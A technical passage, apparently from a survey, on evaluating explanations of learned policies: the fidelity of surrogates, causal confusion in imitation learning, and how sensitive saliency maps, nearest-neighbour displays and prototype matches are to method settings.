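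| Surrogate | Agreement with the policy | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, DAgger | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Tree, VIPER | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| Tree, FIPE | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| Nearest neighbours, FIPE | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| Support vector machine, FIPE | 76.9% | 78.8% |

The surrogates' agreement with the policy varies by less than three percentage points, while their share of games won ranges from almost none to more than three quarters. The surrogate with the highest agreement loses most of its games. Liu and colleagues had an interest in their own method coming out ahead, but the mismatch between agreement and games won does not depend on which method is best. The surrogates must be making different mistakes, and agreement counts all mistakes equally. Liu and colleagues suggest that VIPER does so badly here because its weighting discards many samples, including rare situations that matter in a complicated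 battle.

### Validation loss and success on robots

Robotics researchers face the same question when they choose which version of an imitation-learned policy to put on a robot. Trying each one takes time, so they would like to rely on validation loss, the policy's error on demonstrations kept out of training. Two recent studies checked whether this works. Both test policies rather than explanations, but they are still relevant to surrogates, because a surrogate learns to imitate a policy in the same way that these policies learn to imitate a demonstrator.

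Cowling trained four kinds of policy to make a small robot arm pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket, using 12 to 200 demonstrations. The study covers 82 trained models and 930 attempts on the real arm. Within each kind of policy, models with lower held-out error succeeded more often, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.88. But the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well, and among models trained on the same number, held-out error did not predict success. Across kinds of policy, those with higher error tended to succeed more often. With 200 demonstrations, the correlation between error and success was +0.90, and the kind with the lowest error succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts across all training sizes.

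Part of this reversal comes from scoring the policies over different numbers of future steps. The larger cause is that the policy with the lowest error failed to move the arm at all in 96% of its attempts. Held-out demonstrations can't contain this failure because the demonstrator always moved. Scoring on them even slightly favors a policy that stays still, since many recordings begin with the arm at rest, when staying still is correct. Two large pretrained policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, can be compared fairly because Cowling scored both over 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded 38% of the time and π0.5 73%. Counting only attempts in which the arm started moving, the success rates were 71% and 73%. So held-out error was informative about the kinds of situation in the recordings but didn't capture the one that was missing. These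 results come from one task on one arm, with about ten attempts for most models.

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compares policies that predict an action directly with policies that start from random noise and refine it into an action over several steps. It reports that both kinds had the same validation loss, but that on one set of human demonstrations the refining policies succeeded 78% of the time and the direct ones 58%. To find out why, the researchers nudged the demonstrated trajectories slightly off course and checked whether each policy's action still resembled what the expert did in nearby states, and the refining policies did better. The two kinds differed in how they behaved just outside the recorded states, which matters because any running policy drifts there.

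Cowling also cites earlier work in which error measured only on the critical parts of a demonstration predicted success better than error over the whole demonstration. This is the same idea as VIPER's weights.

### Causal confusion

A policy can also do well on held-out data but fail in use because it has learned to rely on the wrong input. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) illustrate this with two driving policies cloned from the same human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard masked. Both copy the recorded driver well, but only the one without the dashboard drives well, because the one that sees the dashboard has learned to brake when the brake light is on.

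A made-up example shows why held-out error does not catch this. Suppose the driver brakes for two seconds once a minute, the camera takes 30 frames per second, and the light lags one frame behind the brake. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong on only two of each minute's 1,800 frames, the one where braking begins and the one just after it ends, so it agrees with the driver 99.9% of the time. But a policy that followed this rule on the road would never brake, because the light comes on only after braking begins.

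To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues took standard tasks, including Mountain Car, a simulated one-legged robot and three Atari games, and added the previous action to what the policy could see. In the Atari games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. All the cloned policies reached near-zero error on held-out data, but those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as the others, or never earned it. In Pong, they earned less reward than the others even though their held-out error was lower.

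They found the same pattern in another group's results for a realistic driving game. A policy that saw the car's recent path had a better validation score than one that did not (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove about half as far (145 distance units against 269) and had roughly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision figures vary widely, but every driving measure was worse for the policy that saw the path.

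Such cues are common. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes policies that see several recent observations and learn to repeat the expert's last action, since people mostly keep doing what they were just doing. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl, so a policy that locates the cup by looking at the bowl succeeds in every training case. Researchers are still working on remedies, such as *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where people look to steer a policy towards the relevant parts of the image.

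This affects explanations in two ways. First, the policy being explained may itself be confused. A faithful explanation of the first driving policy has to mention the brake light, even though the human driver braked for pedestrians and an explanation that mentions them would look far more sensible. Second, the surrogate can be confused even when the policy is not. If the surrogate's inputs reveal the soldier's last move, a tree that splits on "did the soldier just step north?" could have excellent fidelity simply because the soldier tends to walk in straight lines. A basic check is to compare any surrogate with a rule that repeats the previous action, because if that rule scores 94%, a tree with 95% fidelity has explained very little.

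### Do models that agree also have the same reasons?

The robot studies compare agreement with success, and neither tells us directly whether two models that agree respond to the same inputs. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured this for language models. They wanted to know whether researchers can study a model whose internals are public and apply the findings to one that they can reach only through a company's interface. Their surrogates are therefore other full-sized models, and nobody trained them to copy the target. They define three main levels of agreement:

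- Prediction fidelity: do the two models give similar answers with similar confidence?
- Attribution fidelity: if we delete part of the input, do the two models' answers shift by similar amounts?
- Mechanistic fidelity: do the models' internal activity patterns respond in similar ways?

They tested eleven models from four families. The main results come from 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage. For every question they recorded how strongly each model leaned towards yes (its prediction), then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change (that sentence's attribution). They scored agreement between two models as r², the share of variation in one model's numbers explained by a straight-line fit to the other's. Models that gave similar answers often relied on different sentences. The median r² over all pairs was 0.718 for predictions and 0.451 for attributions, and every pair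 agreed less on attributions than on predictions.

Part of that gap arises because all the models know many of the right answers, which alone makes their predictions similar. For Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, prediction fidelity was 0.66 over all questions, but when the questions were split by which of the two answers was correct, it was 0.42 in one group and 0.35 in the other. Controlling for the correct answer narrowed the gap between predictions and attributions, and on questions that both models got right, the gap reversed. The result still shows that matching predictions do not imply matching attributions, but the pooled numbers exaggerate the gap.

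Fidelity can overstate how well a surrogate copies the policy if the correct action is obvious in most test states. A surrogate that has learned the task will agree with the policy in those states without having copied anything particular to it, just as any two competent drivers stop at a red light even if they otherwise drive differently. Agreement is more informative in states where several actions would be reasonable.

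Two models can agree closely on an internal measurement that has almost nothing to do with what drives their answers. Among the five models whose internals were available, attention (how strongly a model weights each part of its input in its internal processing) was very similar from one model to another, with a median of 0.904. But one model's attention accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how another's answers changed when sentences were deleted.

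### Fidelity to the model and fidelity to the task

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, raises a different objection to fidelity, which is that a surrogate can match a network closely but miss what makes the network better than a simple model. Eshbaugh trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate matched those outputs with an R² of 0.92. For real costs, its R² was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data.

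Eshbaugh then used house prices in California, training on the middle 80% of incomes. Fidelity was about 0.65 for both the middle group and the highest incomes. The surrogate predicted prices worse than the network in the middle group but better in the high-income group, where it only partly copied the network's errors. Fidelity fell to 0.29 among the lowest incomes, so the score again depended on which incomes were in the test set.

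These results concern the signal in the data, not the network's reasons. The surrogate should not be used as a guide to insurance costs, but this is not a flaw in an explanation of the network, because a good explanation of a model should reproduce its mistakes. For policies, earning the reward corresponds to predicting the true cost, and the StarCraft surrogates have already shown that reward and agreement with the policy do not always rise together.

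### What held-out error can settle

Low fidelity does refute a surrogate. If a tree outputs "attack" in a state where the policy steps north, the tree's reason for attacking can't be the policy's reason for stepping north. A tree that agrees with the policy 60% of the time is not worth considering as an explanation of the whole policy, however sensible it looks. The test is easy to run, requires no theory, user study or other human judgement, and removes many bad explanations early.

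The refutation applies to the surrogate as a whole, not necessarily to each factor in it. Discarding every surrogate with a middling score could eliminate the only one that includes the right factor, such as the soldier's tree, which has the right distance but the wrong threshold.

Engineers can also put the surrogate tree in control and retire the network. The tree is then the policy, and its branches are the actual rules behind each action. VIPER was designed for this use, because it is much easier to prove things about trees than about neural networks. For a simplified game of Pong, the program meant to prove that the tree never misses the ball found a starting position from which it does, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, one check covered only the first ten time steps and used simplified physics. These proofs don't apply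 to the original network, and they don't need to, because it is no longer in control. The tree does need to perform well on its own trajectories, but that is more a matter of reward and safety than of fidelity.

Problems arise when people put the network in control and use the tree to explain it. Liu and colleagues state that this practice assumes two systems can be treated as equivalent if they produce the same trajectories over a finite number of runs. They acknowledge that equal outputs do not establish equal processes, but say they rely on outputs because they regard the network's internal logic as unknown.

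### Getting more from the same recording

Researchers can get more than a single average from held-out data with almost no extra effort. They can report fidelity separately for each action and for rare kinds of state, and compare it with the scores of trivial rules such as "always take the most common action". They can also let the surrogate act and score it on the states it reaches, since the policy is a program and they can run it on any state to get its action.

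When there are two rival surrogates, the most useful states are those in which they output different actions. Everywhere else they are right or wrong together. If they differ in a share q of the test states, and match the policy in shares m₁ and m₂ of those, then

fidelity of the first − fidelity of the second = q × (m₁ − m₂).

If two surrogates disagree in 5% of cases (q = 0.05), their fidelity can differ by at most five percentage points. The difference is that large only when one surrogate matches the policy in all of those cases and the other matches it in none.

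De Haan and colleagues use disagreement in this way to resolve causal confusion. They train one network while randomly hiding some of its inputs, so that it contains a policy for every possible subset of inputs. They let a mixture of these policies act, then ask the expert for the right action only in the states where the policies disagree most. The subset whose policy best predicts the expert's answers is their estimate of what the expert responds to. They report needing far fewer questions than DAgger. Each question takes a human expert's time, but if the expert is a trained policy, researchers can ask as many as they like. The method requires inputs that separate cleanly into meaningful factors, and the number of subsets doubles with each added factor. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* notes that de Haan and colleagues demonstrated it in simplified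 environments with a misleading cue added on purpose.

Averaging over only the states where two surrogates disagree can still favor the wrong one. In the earlier example with two cues, the surrogate on the wrong cue would again score higher, because it matches the policy in 294 of the 488 states where the surrogates differ. The pattern of the errors is more informative than their number. If a surrogate fails every time some describable condition holds, as that one does whenever the cues conflict, it has probably left out a factor that the policy uses, and the failures show where to look for it. Errors with no such pattern more likely mean that the surrogate is too coarse.

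## Sensitivity tests: choosing the settings of an explanation method

The reason an explanation method gives can depend on its settings. Suppose a saliency map of the soldier's step north highlights the villager with a 10-pixel-wide patch and the skeleton with a 30-pixel patch. The policy is the same both times, so the difference comes from the method. In a sensitivity test, the tester holds the policy and the state fixed, varies one setting of the method, and measures how much the explanation changes.

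If e(s; h) is the explanation of the action in state s under setting h, and h₀ is a reference setting such as the software's default, then

sensitivity at s = 1 − average over h of similarity(e(s; h₀), e(s; h)).

The similarity measure depends on the form of the explanation. For saliency maps it can be a correlation between pixel values, and for nearest neighbours it can be the share of cases that two displays have in common. For example, two displays of five frames each with two frames in common have a similarity of 0.4.

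### SAM

In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) ran what they describe as the first systematic study of this kind. They studied image classifiers, but researchers use many of the same methods to make saliency maps for policies. They took 1,735 photographs that four networks all classified correctly. Two of the networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, were trained in the usual way. The other two, which the researchers call robust, had the same designs but had learned to ignore tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels.

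They tested seven methods, and the table gives results for four of them on the two versions of ResNet. The scores are structural similarity, a standard measure that equals 1 for identical pictures.

| Method | How it makes a map | Setting varied | Ordinary ResNet | Robust ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Averages gradients over noisy copies of the image | Number of copies (50 against 100 to 800) | 0.79 | 0.98 |
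| Sliding patch | Covers one square at a time and records the change in output | Patch width (53 pixels against 52 and 54) | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Sliding patch | As above | Patch width (29 pixels against 5 to 53) | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| LIME | Greys out random segments and fits a linear model | Random seed | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Searches for the smallest blur that removes the prediction | Random seed | 0.72 | 0.95 |

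LIME's score is the most striking, because the seed only determines which segments the program hides. Running LIME twice on the same photograph, with the same network and settings, can produce two quite different maps.

Object size explains the patch results. Bansal and colleagues drew a tennis ball on a blank image, once 19 pixels wide and once 84. Patches of up to 29 pixels gave an empty map for the large ball, because they hid too little of it to affect the output. For the small ball, the highlighted square grew with the patch until it was much bigger than the ball. The right patch width therefore depends on the size of the object the network responds to, which is one of the things the map should reveal.

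SmoothGrad and Meaningful Perturbation also gave steadier explanations for networks trained to be robust, but LIME and the sliding patch did not do so consistently. A sensitivity test therefore measures the method and the network together, so a setting that is safe for one policy may not be safe for another.

### Why average scores hid the instability

Papers that compare saliency methods usually report an accuracy score averaged over a dataset. One such score, insertion, adds pixels to a blank image in the saliency map's order of importance and measures how quickly the network's output recovers. Bansal and colleagues found that these averages barely reflected the instability of individual maps.

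For LIME on the ordinary ResNet, changing the seed typically changed a single image's insertion score by 0.042, and the average score was 0.72. If the scores of different images change independently, the average over 1,735 images changes by only 0.042 ÷ √1,735, or about 0.001, because some maps get better, others get worse, and the changes mostly cancel.

An average score can show the effect of a setting that shifts the scores of most maps in the same direction. In LIME, changing the number of segments shifted the average insertion score 130 times as much as changing the seed did. But a person who wants to know why the soldier stepped north has only the map of that decision, and an average over a thousand other decisions helps little if that map depends on the seed.

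A setting can also hide a difference between networks. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of copies in SmoothGrad, the ordinary ResNet's maps became more similar to the robust ResNet's plain gradient maps, with similarity rising by up to 1.4 times. Someone comparing two policies through smoothed maps could wrongly conclude that they rely on the same parts of the screen because smoothing made the maps look alike.

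### Later findings

Later studies found the same problem in other explanation methods. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) examines methods that explain an output by the training cases that influenced it. It scores them by comparing the predicted effects of changing the training data with the outputs of models retrained on the changed data. Raising one method's stabilizing constant from 0.0001 to 0.01 roughly tripled its score. The best settings varied with the dataset and the model, and the effect of one setting often depended on another. Testing settings one at a time, as *SAM* did, can therefore miss combinations that matter.

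The tests used to grade explanations have settings too. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) cites several studies in which choices such as the similarity measure or the way of normalizing a map affected an evaluation's outcome. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* also discusses choices in how to display a map. A map of a color image has three values per pixel, which a program must merge to display the map. Keeping only the largest absolute value discards whether the pixel counted for or against the output.

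Some settings only affect precision. Using more noisy copies in SmoothGrad, or more samples in LIME, gives a better estimate of the same quantity. Patch width, blur width, the number of neighbours and the distance measure instead determine which quantity is estimated. Covering a 5-pixel square and covering a 50-pixel square are different experiments on the policy, and more computing time will not make their results converge. The usual rules for choosing settings mostly ignore this distinction.

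### Choosing the lowest held-out error

For surrogates and for neighbours that vote, people usually choose the setting with the lowest held-out error. This rewards matching the policy's actions, and in the two-cue example it favored the surrogate that relied on the wrong cue. With neighbours it can fail in a different way, because the policy may take the same action in two cases for different reasons.

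Here is an example with invented numbers. A soldier's policy steps north if the villager is far away to the north, or if the soldier is hurt and safety lies north. In the present state, the soldier is hurt and the villager is close by. We predict the action by a vote among the k nearest stored cases and measure the error of this prediction on 1,000 held-out states. The last three columns describe the neighbours of the present state.

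| k | Held-out error | Neighbours stepping north | Of these, soldier hurt | Of these, villager far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.0% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 15 | 5.8% | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| 25 | 6.1% | 22 | 7 | 15 |

The rule picks k = 15. Of the 14 neighbours that step north, nine do so because the villager is far away, so a person looking at the display would probably conclude, wrongly, that the soldier is going to the villager. With k = 3, the display would have shown the right reason. The larger k has a lower error because more votes smooth out odd cases, and a neighbour that steps north for a different reason still votes for the correct action.

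The error does not even separate these settings clearly. As with rival surrogates, only the states in which exactly one of two settings is wrong affect the comparison. If, among N test states, the first alone is wrong in b and the second alone in c, then

difference in error = (b − c) ÷ N, with a standard error of about √(b + c) ÷ N.

Suppose only k = 3 is wrong in 36 states and only k = 15 is wrong in 24. Their error rates then differ by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.8, so the difference is less than two standard errors. Suppose the same comparison between k = 1 and k = 15 gives counts of 61 and 29. The difference is then 3.2 points with a standard error of 0.9, which is enough to rule out k = 1. The real uncertainty, calculated across episodes, would be larger.

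### Matching the output on the case at hand

Settings can also be chosen separately for each explanation. *BELLATREX* (Dedja, Nakano and colleagues, 2022) does this for random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. To explain one prediction, the method keeps the trees whose outputs are closest to the forest's, groups them by the features they split on, and shows one rule from each group. Its settings are the number of trees to keep (20, 50 or 80), the number of dimensions used in grouping (2, 5 or all), and the number of rules to show (1, 2 or 3). For each prediction, it tries all 27 combinations and keeps the one whose rules give a weighted average closest to the forest's output.

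This tuning requires no validation set, since the forest supplies the target. Dedja and colleagues measured accuracy against the true labels, which the tuning never uses, so it does not inflate their results. On 24 datasets with two classes, the difference between their method and the full forest was not statistically significant.

But the selection criterion optimizes agreement on a single output, and many combinations of reasons can give the same output. Suppose the forest outputs 0.70. Two equally weighted rules that output 0.95 and 0.45 average 0.70, so they score better than a single rule that outputs 0.68, even if most of the forest's trees use the same features as the single rule. *BELLATREX* limits the damage by showing only rules that come from trees in the forest, a safeguard that an outside surrogate for a neural network lacks.

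Choosing settings case by case also almost guarantees agreement with the policy. If five settings each match the policy's action 70% of the time, independently, at least one matches in 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% of cases. Real settings tend to match in the same cases, so the true figure would be lower. Still, a researcher who adjusts k for each state until the neighbours' vote matches the policy's action can't cite that match as evidence for the explanation.

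### Stopping where the explanation stops changing

A third approach is to increase or decrease a setting until the explanation converges. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted their metrics into 41 groups, one of which is sensitivity to settings. They cite earlier work that chose settings in the region where explanations converge.

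This is a good rule for settings that only affect precision. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) describes a method that shows which parts of an input affect its distance from another item in latent space by hiding random parts and measuring the distance again. Maps made with different random masks became more alike as the number of masks grew. The default is 1,000 masks, but the paper warns that its figures do not carry over to every use, so a user would need to repeat the check.

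Checking the map at only a few steps of the search can mislead. When Bansal and colleagues ran Meaningful Perturbation on a photograph of a couch, the ordinary ResNet's map looked stable at steps 209, 379 and 409 but noisy at steps 289, 309, 319 and 449. Someone who looked only at the three stable steps would have concluded that the search had settled.

The rule can lead to useless extremes for settings that define the quantity. A patch that covers the whole screen has the same effect wherever it is centred, so the map becomes flat and stays flat. If k includes every stored case, the display is the same for every state and the vote always gives the most common action. Both explanations stop changing because they no longer contain information about the present state.

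### Tuning on a perturbation score

Saliency maps have no held-out error to tune on, so some researchers instead use a score computed by changing the input and recording the policy's response. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) tried 4,918 combinations of settings across three methods on game-playing policies. It kept those with the best insertion scores, averaged over two ways of filling in missing pixels (black and random), and considered only settings that produced a map within three seconds.

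This is a clear improvement on tuning by eye, because the score depends on the policy's output. But with thousands of combinations, the best score is partly luck. If 4,918 settings were equally good and their scores varied independently, the best score would still be more than three standard errors above the average. The benchmark's settings were not independent, so the effect would be smaller, but the best score still needs checking on fresh states. Reinforcement learning has no ready-made test set, so the benchmark's states had to be selected from gameplay.

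There is also a more basic objection. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that such scores are circular. Let m(s) be the policy's probability of stepping north, and let I be an explanation that gives each input feature an importance. A common type of score treats I as a set of slopes, uses it to predict m in slightly altered states s′, and averages the squared error:

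loss(I) = average over s′ of [m(s′) − m(s) − I · (s′ − s)]².

An explanation method that returns whichever I minimizes this loss gets the best possible score by construction. Rawal and colleagues show that familiar methods do this for different ways of altering the states. Adding Gaussian noise gives LIME, shrinking that noise towards zero gives the gradient, and a particular way of replacing features with average values gives SHAP. How these methods rank therefore depends largely on how the test alters the states. Tuning has the same problem, because a score that uses noise of a certain width will favor an explanation method that uses the same width.

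They extend the argument to PGI, a widely used score that alters the features an explanation ranks highest and measures the average change in output. PGI does not fit slopes, so the equation does not describe it exactly, but the argument still works. A method that makes the same alterations as PGI and ranks features by how much the output changes will get the best possible PGI.

PGI's noise width is also hard to choose. Rawal and colleagues describe a model with two inputs that outputs 1 whenever the first is positive and ignores the second. At the point (2, 2), noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes the first input below zero about three times in 100,000, so PGI is practically zero whichever input the explanation names. With a standard deviation of 2, the first input falls below zero 16% of the time, and PGI is higher for an explanation that correctly names it. But wide noise also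 produces more inputs unlike any in the data. Rawal and colleagues conclude that choosing the width well would require already knowing the right explanation.

A high perturbation score still shows that the policy responds to the named features under the particular changes tested. The reasoning becomes circular when researchers use the score to argue that one explanation method is more faithful than another, or that one noise width is correct.

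### The proposed alternative

Rawal and colleagues propose a score called AXE, which never alters an input. For each state, it works as follows:

1. Take the n features that the explanation ranks highest.
2. Find the k recorded states that are most similar on those features alone.
3. Predict the model's output by a vote of those k states.

AXE is the share of states in which this prediction is right. The idea is that knowing the important features should be enough to predict what the model does.

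To test AXE, Rawal and colleagues used models that base their decisions on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, but are built so that LIME or SHAP names a harmless feature, called a foil. These models discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP use to query them. Rawal and colleagues then wrote explanations by hand, some naming the protected attribute and some a foil. In all ten tests, AXE gave a higher score to the explanations that named the protected attribute. PGI failed in three of the ten, and its companion PGU, which alters the least important features instead, failed in seven.

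These results show that AXE is not biased towards LIME and SHAP in the way the other two are. Its own settings also seem to matter less, since k = 1, 3, 5 and 9 gave broadly similar rankings in a separate comparison of seven explanation methods.

AXE does not escape the general problem, though. A method that searches for the features with the highest AXE will come first in any comparison judged by AXE. AXE measures how well features predict the output, and a feature can predict the output without the model using it. In the ten tests no foil scored above 0.77, so none was a close stand-in for the protected attribute. The tests did not cover the harder case in which a harmless feature predicts the output almost perfectly.

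In an invented example, a model outputs 1 when inputs x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and 0 otherwise, and both signs are equally common. A third input, z, matches the output in 90% of recorded cases, but the model ignores it. With n = 1, an explanation that names x₁ scores about 0.5, because x₁ alone does not help predict the output, while an explanation that names z scores 0.9. Rawal and colleagues suggest combining the scores for all values of n, but here the average still favours the ranking that puts the ignored input first. With plenty of data and a large enough k, the correct ranking (x₁, x₂, z) scores about 0.5, 1 and 1 for n = 1, 2 and 3, which averages 0.83. The ranking (z, x₁, x₂) scores about 0.9, 0.9 and 1, which averages 0.93.

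Changing z and running the model again would show that z does nothing, but AXE excludes such changes by design. Rawal and colleagues have a good reason for this, since a model's behavior on unrealistic inputs may be irrelevant or even rigged. However, it leaves AXE unable to distinguish between two features that always occur together in the recording. Policies often run in simulators, where researchers can create new states that are realistic, so excluding all altered states is stricter than necessary.

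### Tuning by eye

The Atari benchmark criticizes the common practice of adjusting the settings until the maps look reasonable. This optimizes plausibility, and it fails worst when the policy is flawed. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when a heatmap highlights the wrong region, a viewer can't tell whether the explanation method failed or correctly exposed a flawed model. Suppose the soldier's policy responds to the score counter in the corner of the screen. A researcher who keeps changing the blur width until the map highlights the villager instead has removed the evidence of that flaw.

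### A procedure for choosing and reporting settings

None of these rules is reliable enough to justify a single setting. It is safer to use one of them to exclude bad settings and then report what the explanation looks like under all the rest:

1. Before looking at any explanations, write down the rule, the range of settings and the claim to be tested, such as "the soldier steps north because it is hurt".
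2. Divide the recording by whole episodes into one part for fitting, one for tuning and one for testing.
3. Apply the rule to the tuning episodes. Keep the best setting and every other whose score can't be distinguished from it, given the uncertainty across episodes.
4. Produce explanations for the test episodes under every setting that remains, and report them all.
5. Treat a claim as unsupported if it holds under some of these settings but not others.

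In the example with neighbours, step 3 removes only k = 1, assuming the error at k = 15 is also indistinguishable from the errors at 5 and 25. The claim that the soldier steps north because it is hurt holds at k = 3 and 5 but fails at 15 and 25, so the display does not support it. The claim is true, so the procedure can reject correct explanations. But a researcher who didn't know that would have no reason to prefer k = 3, and choosing it because it fits the expected explanation would be tuning by eye again.

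For saliency maps, there may be no acceptable score to apply in step 3, so researchers would have to rely on the range from step 1. They could test the default, half of it and double it, and drop only settings with a demonstrable fault, such as an empty map. If they do use a score, they need to vary its settings too. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), for example, varies the settings of LIME and SHAP, and separately varies the size of the perturbation in its own metric, to check whether its conclusions depend on either.

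Averaging the explanations over all settings can hide the conflict between them. If half of the soldier's maps highlight the villager and half the skeleton, their average highlights both, although no single map does. However, *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* reports that an average of maps from different methods beat a randomly chosen method on many metrics.

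Sometimes a claim changes with a setting because both versions are true. A 5-pixel patch over the villager may leave the policy's action unchanged, while a patch 30 pixels wide changes it. Researchers can report this by including the setting in the claim, as in "covering 30 pixels around the villager changes the action, and covering 5 does not". The claim then doesn't depend on which patch width they prefer.

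A stable explanation can still be wrong. A method that always highlights the top-left pixel is perfectly stable, and a tree that splits on the wrong cue may do so at every depth from two to ten. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* lists robustness, meaning stability under small changes to the input, separately from faithfulness, and stability under changes of setting is just as distinct from faithfulness. The procedure can therefore only reject claims. A claim that survives still needs evidence that the policy uses the factor it names.

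Selecting for stability can make explanations worse. *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) tested SmoothGrad and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes importance backwards through the network one layer at a time. In both, more smoothing made the maps more stable but less sensitive to what was specific to each class. Researchers can guard against this by also comparing maps across actions. If the map looks the same when the soldier attacks as when it steps north, the smoothing is too strong, even if the map hardly changes between settings.

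## Visual inspection: nearest neighbours and saliency maps

After choosing a method and its settings, researchers usually print a few explanations and let readers judge them. With a saliency map, readers check whether the bright patches fall on something relevant. With a nearest-neighbour explanation, they check whether the retrieved cases resemble the present one. Both checks mainly test plausibility. Whether they show anything more depends on how the researchers made the picture and what the reader concludes from it.

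### Making a nearest-neighbour display

A nearest-neighbour display compares states by the distance between vectors that an encoder computes from them. The encoder is usually the policy's own network up to some layer. Early layers tend to preserve what the screen looks like, while the last layer before the output tends to preserve what determines the action. Some encoders also use earlier observations, so two identical frames can get different vectors. The distance is usually the straight-line distance or the cosine distance, which compares only the vectors' directions.

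The display can only show cases that have been stored. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* reports that a search through 25 million stored game states did not always find one close to the query. Nearest-neighbour search returns k cases however far they are from the query, so readers need to see the distances as well as the pictures.

Someone also has to choose which queries to print. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* prints the neighbours of all 20 of its queries. When a paper prints only three or four, readers need to know who picked them and whether that person had already seen the results.

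Suppose the display for the soldier's step north contains five earlier frames in which a skeleton is close to a villager. A reader might take any of three claims from it:

- **The cases look alike.** A person would say that the five frames show the same situation as the present one.
- **The policy represents them alike.** The policy's network treats the six frames as similar, and for the same features that a person notices.
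- **The stored cases caused the action.** The soldier steps north now because the policy learned from those five frames.

Looking at the display can confirm only that the cases look alike.

### When people and networks disagree about similarity

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether images that look alike to people are also alike to the network. They studied ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares patches of a photograph with prototypes, much as ProtoX does for game-playing policies. Each prototype is a patch from a training photograph. If d is the distance in latent space between a patch and a prototype, their similarity score is

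score = log[(d + 1) ÷ (d + ε)],

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7. Hoffmann and colleagues call a score of 4 very high, and reaching it takes a distance of less than 0.02.

Researchers trained three versions of ProtoPNet to recognize 200 species of bird. In one experiment, they took a photograph in which the network had sensibly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. They then searched for a small change to the pixels that would lower the score at the head and raise it at the stomach. They let each color value change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too small a change for people to see. The network then matched the head prototype to the stomach with a very high score, and it still named the right species. So the network can treat two patches as nearly identical even when a person sees a head in one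 and a stomach in the other.

In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues tested the reverse. They compressed the training photographs of 100 species as low-quality JPEG files and left those of the other 100 species uncompressed. When they gave the network an uncompressed test photograph of a species from the compressed group, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although compressed and uncompressed photographs look almost the same to a person. Accuracy dropped too, so the network had been using traces of compression to recognize species. The display did not reveal this, because it showed only one bird's wing beside another's.

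The noise in the first experiment was designed to fool the network, and a policy's inputs may never contain anything like it. The JPEG experiment is more worrying because files from different sources often differ in compression. A robotics lab could easily record its successful demonstrations with one camera and its failures with another. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images made the matches more robust but reduced accuracy.

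Later work on prototypes has not closed this gap. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 papers on prototype models and describes one bird classifier that gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to patches that people may find quite dissimilar. Early models often learned prototypes that showed the background. Prototypes usually appear as rectangles that contain several things, so viewers can pick out whichever one confirms what they already believe. The review found no standard way to evaluate these models.

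Even when a match looks right, a viewer can't tell what it is based on. If two patches both show a white pelican's beak, the network may be matching the color, the shape or the texture. To separate these, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, changed the photograph's hue, contrast, saturation, shape or texture, one at a time, and recorded how far the similarity score fell. For one prototype taken from a green bird, the spotted catbird, the score depended on texture, contrast and shape, and changing the hue made little difference. The network was apparently matching the bird's spots, although a viewer would probably look for something green.

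### Distance and use

A policy can represent two states as similar overall and still act on the small difference between them. Straight-line distance between two standardized encodings weights each number equally, but the layers after the encoder don't. Suppose 100 of the encoder's numbers describe the room and 4 describe the position of a cube that a robot has to lift. The nearest neighbours will mostly show the same room with the cube in different places, even if the policy relies entirely on the 4 numbers.

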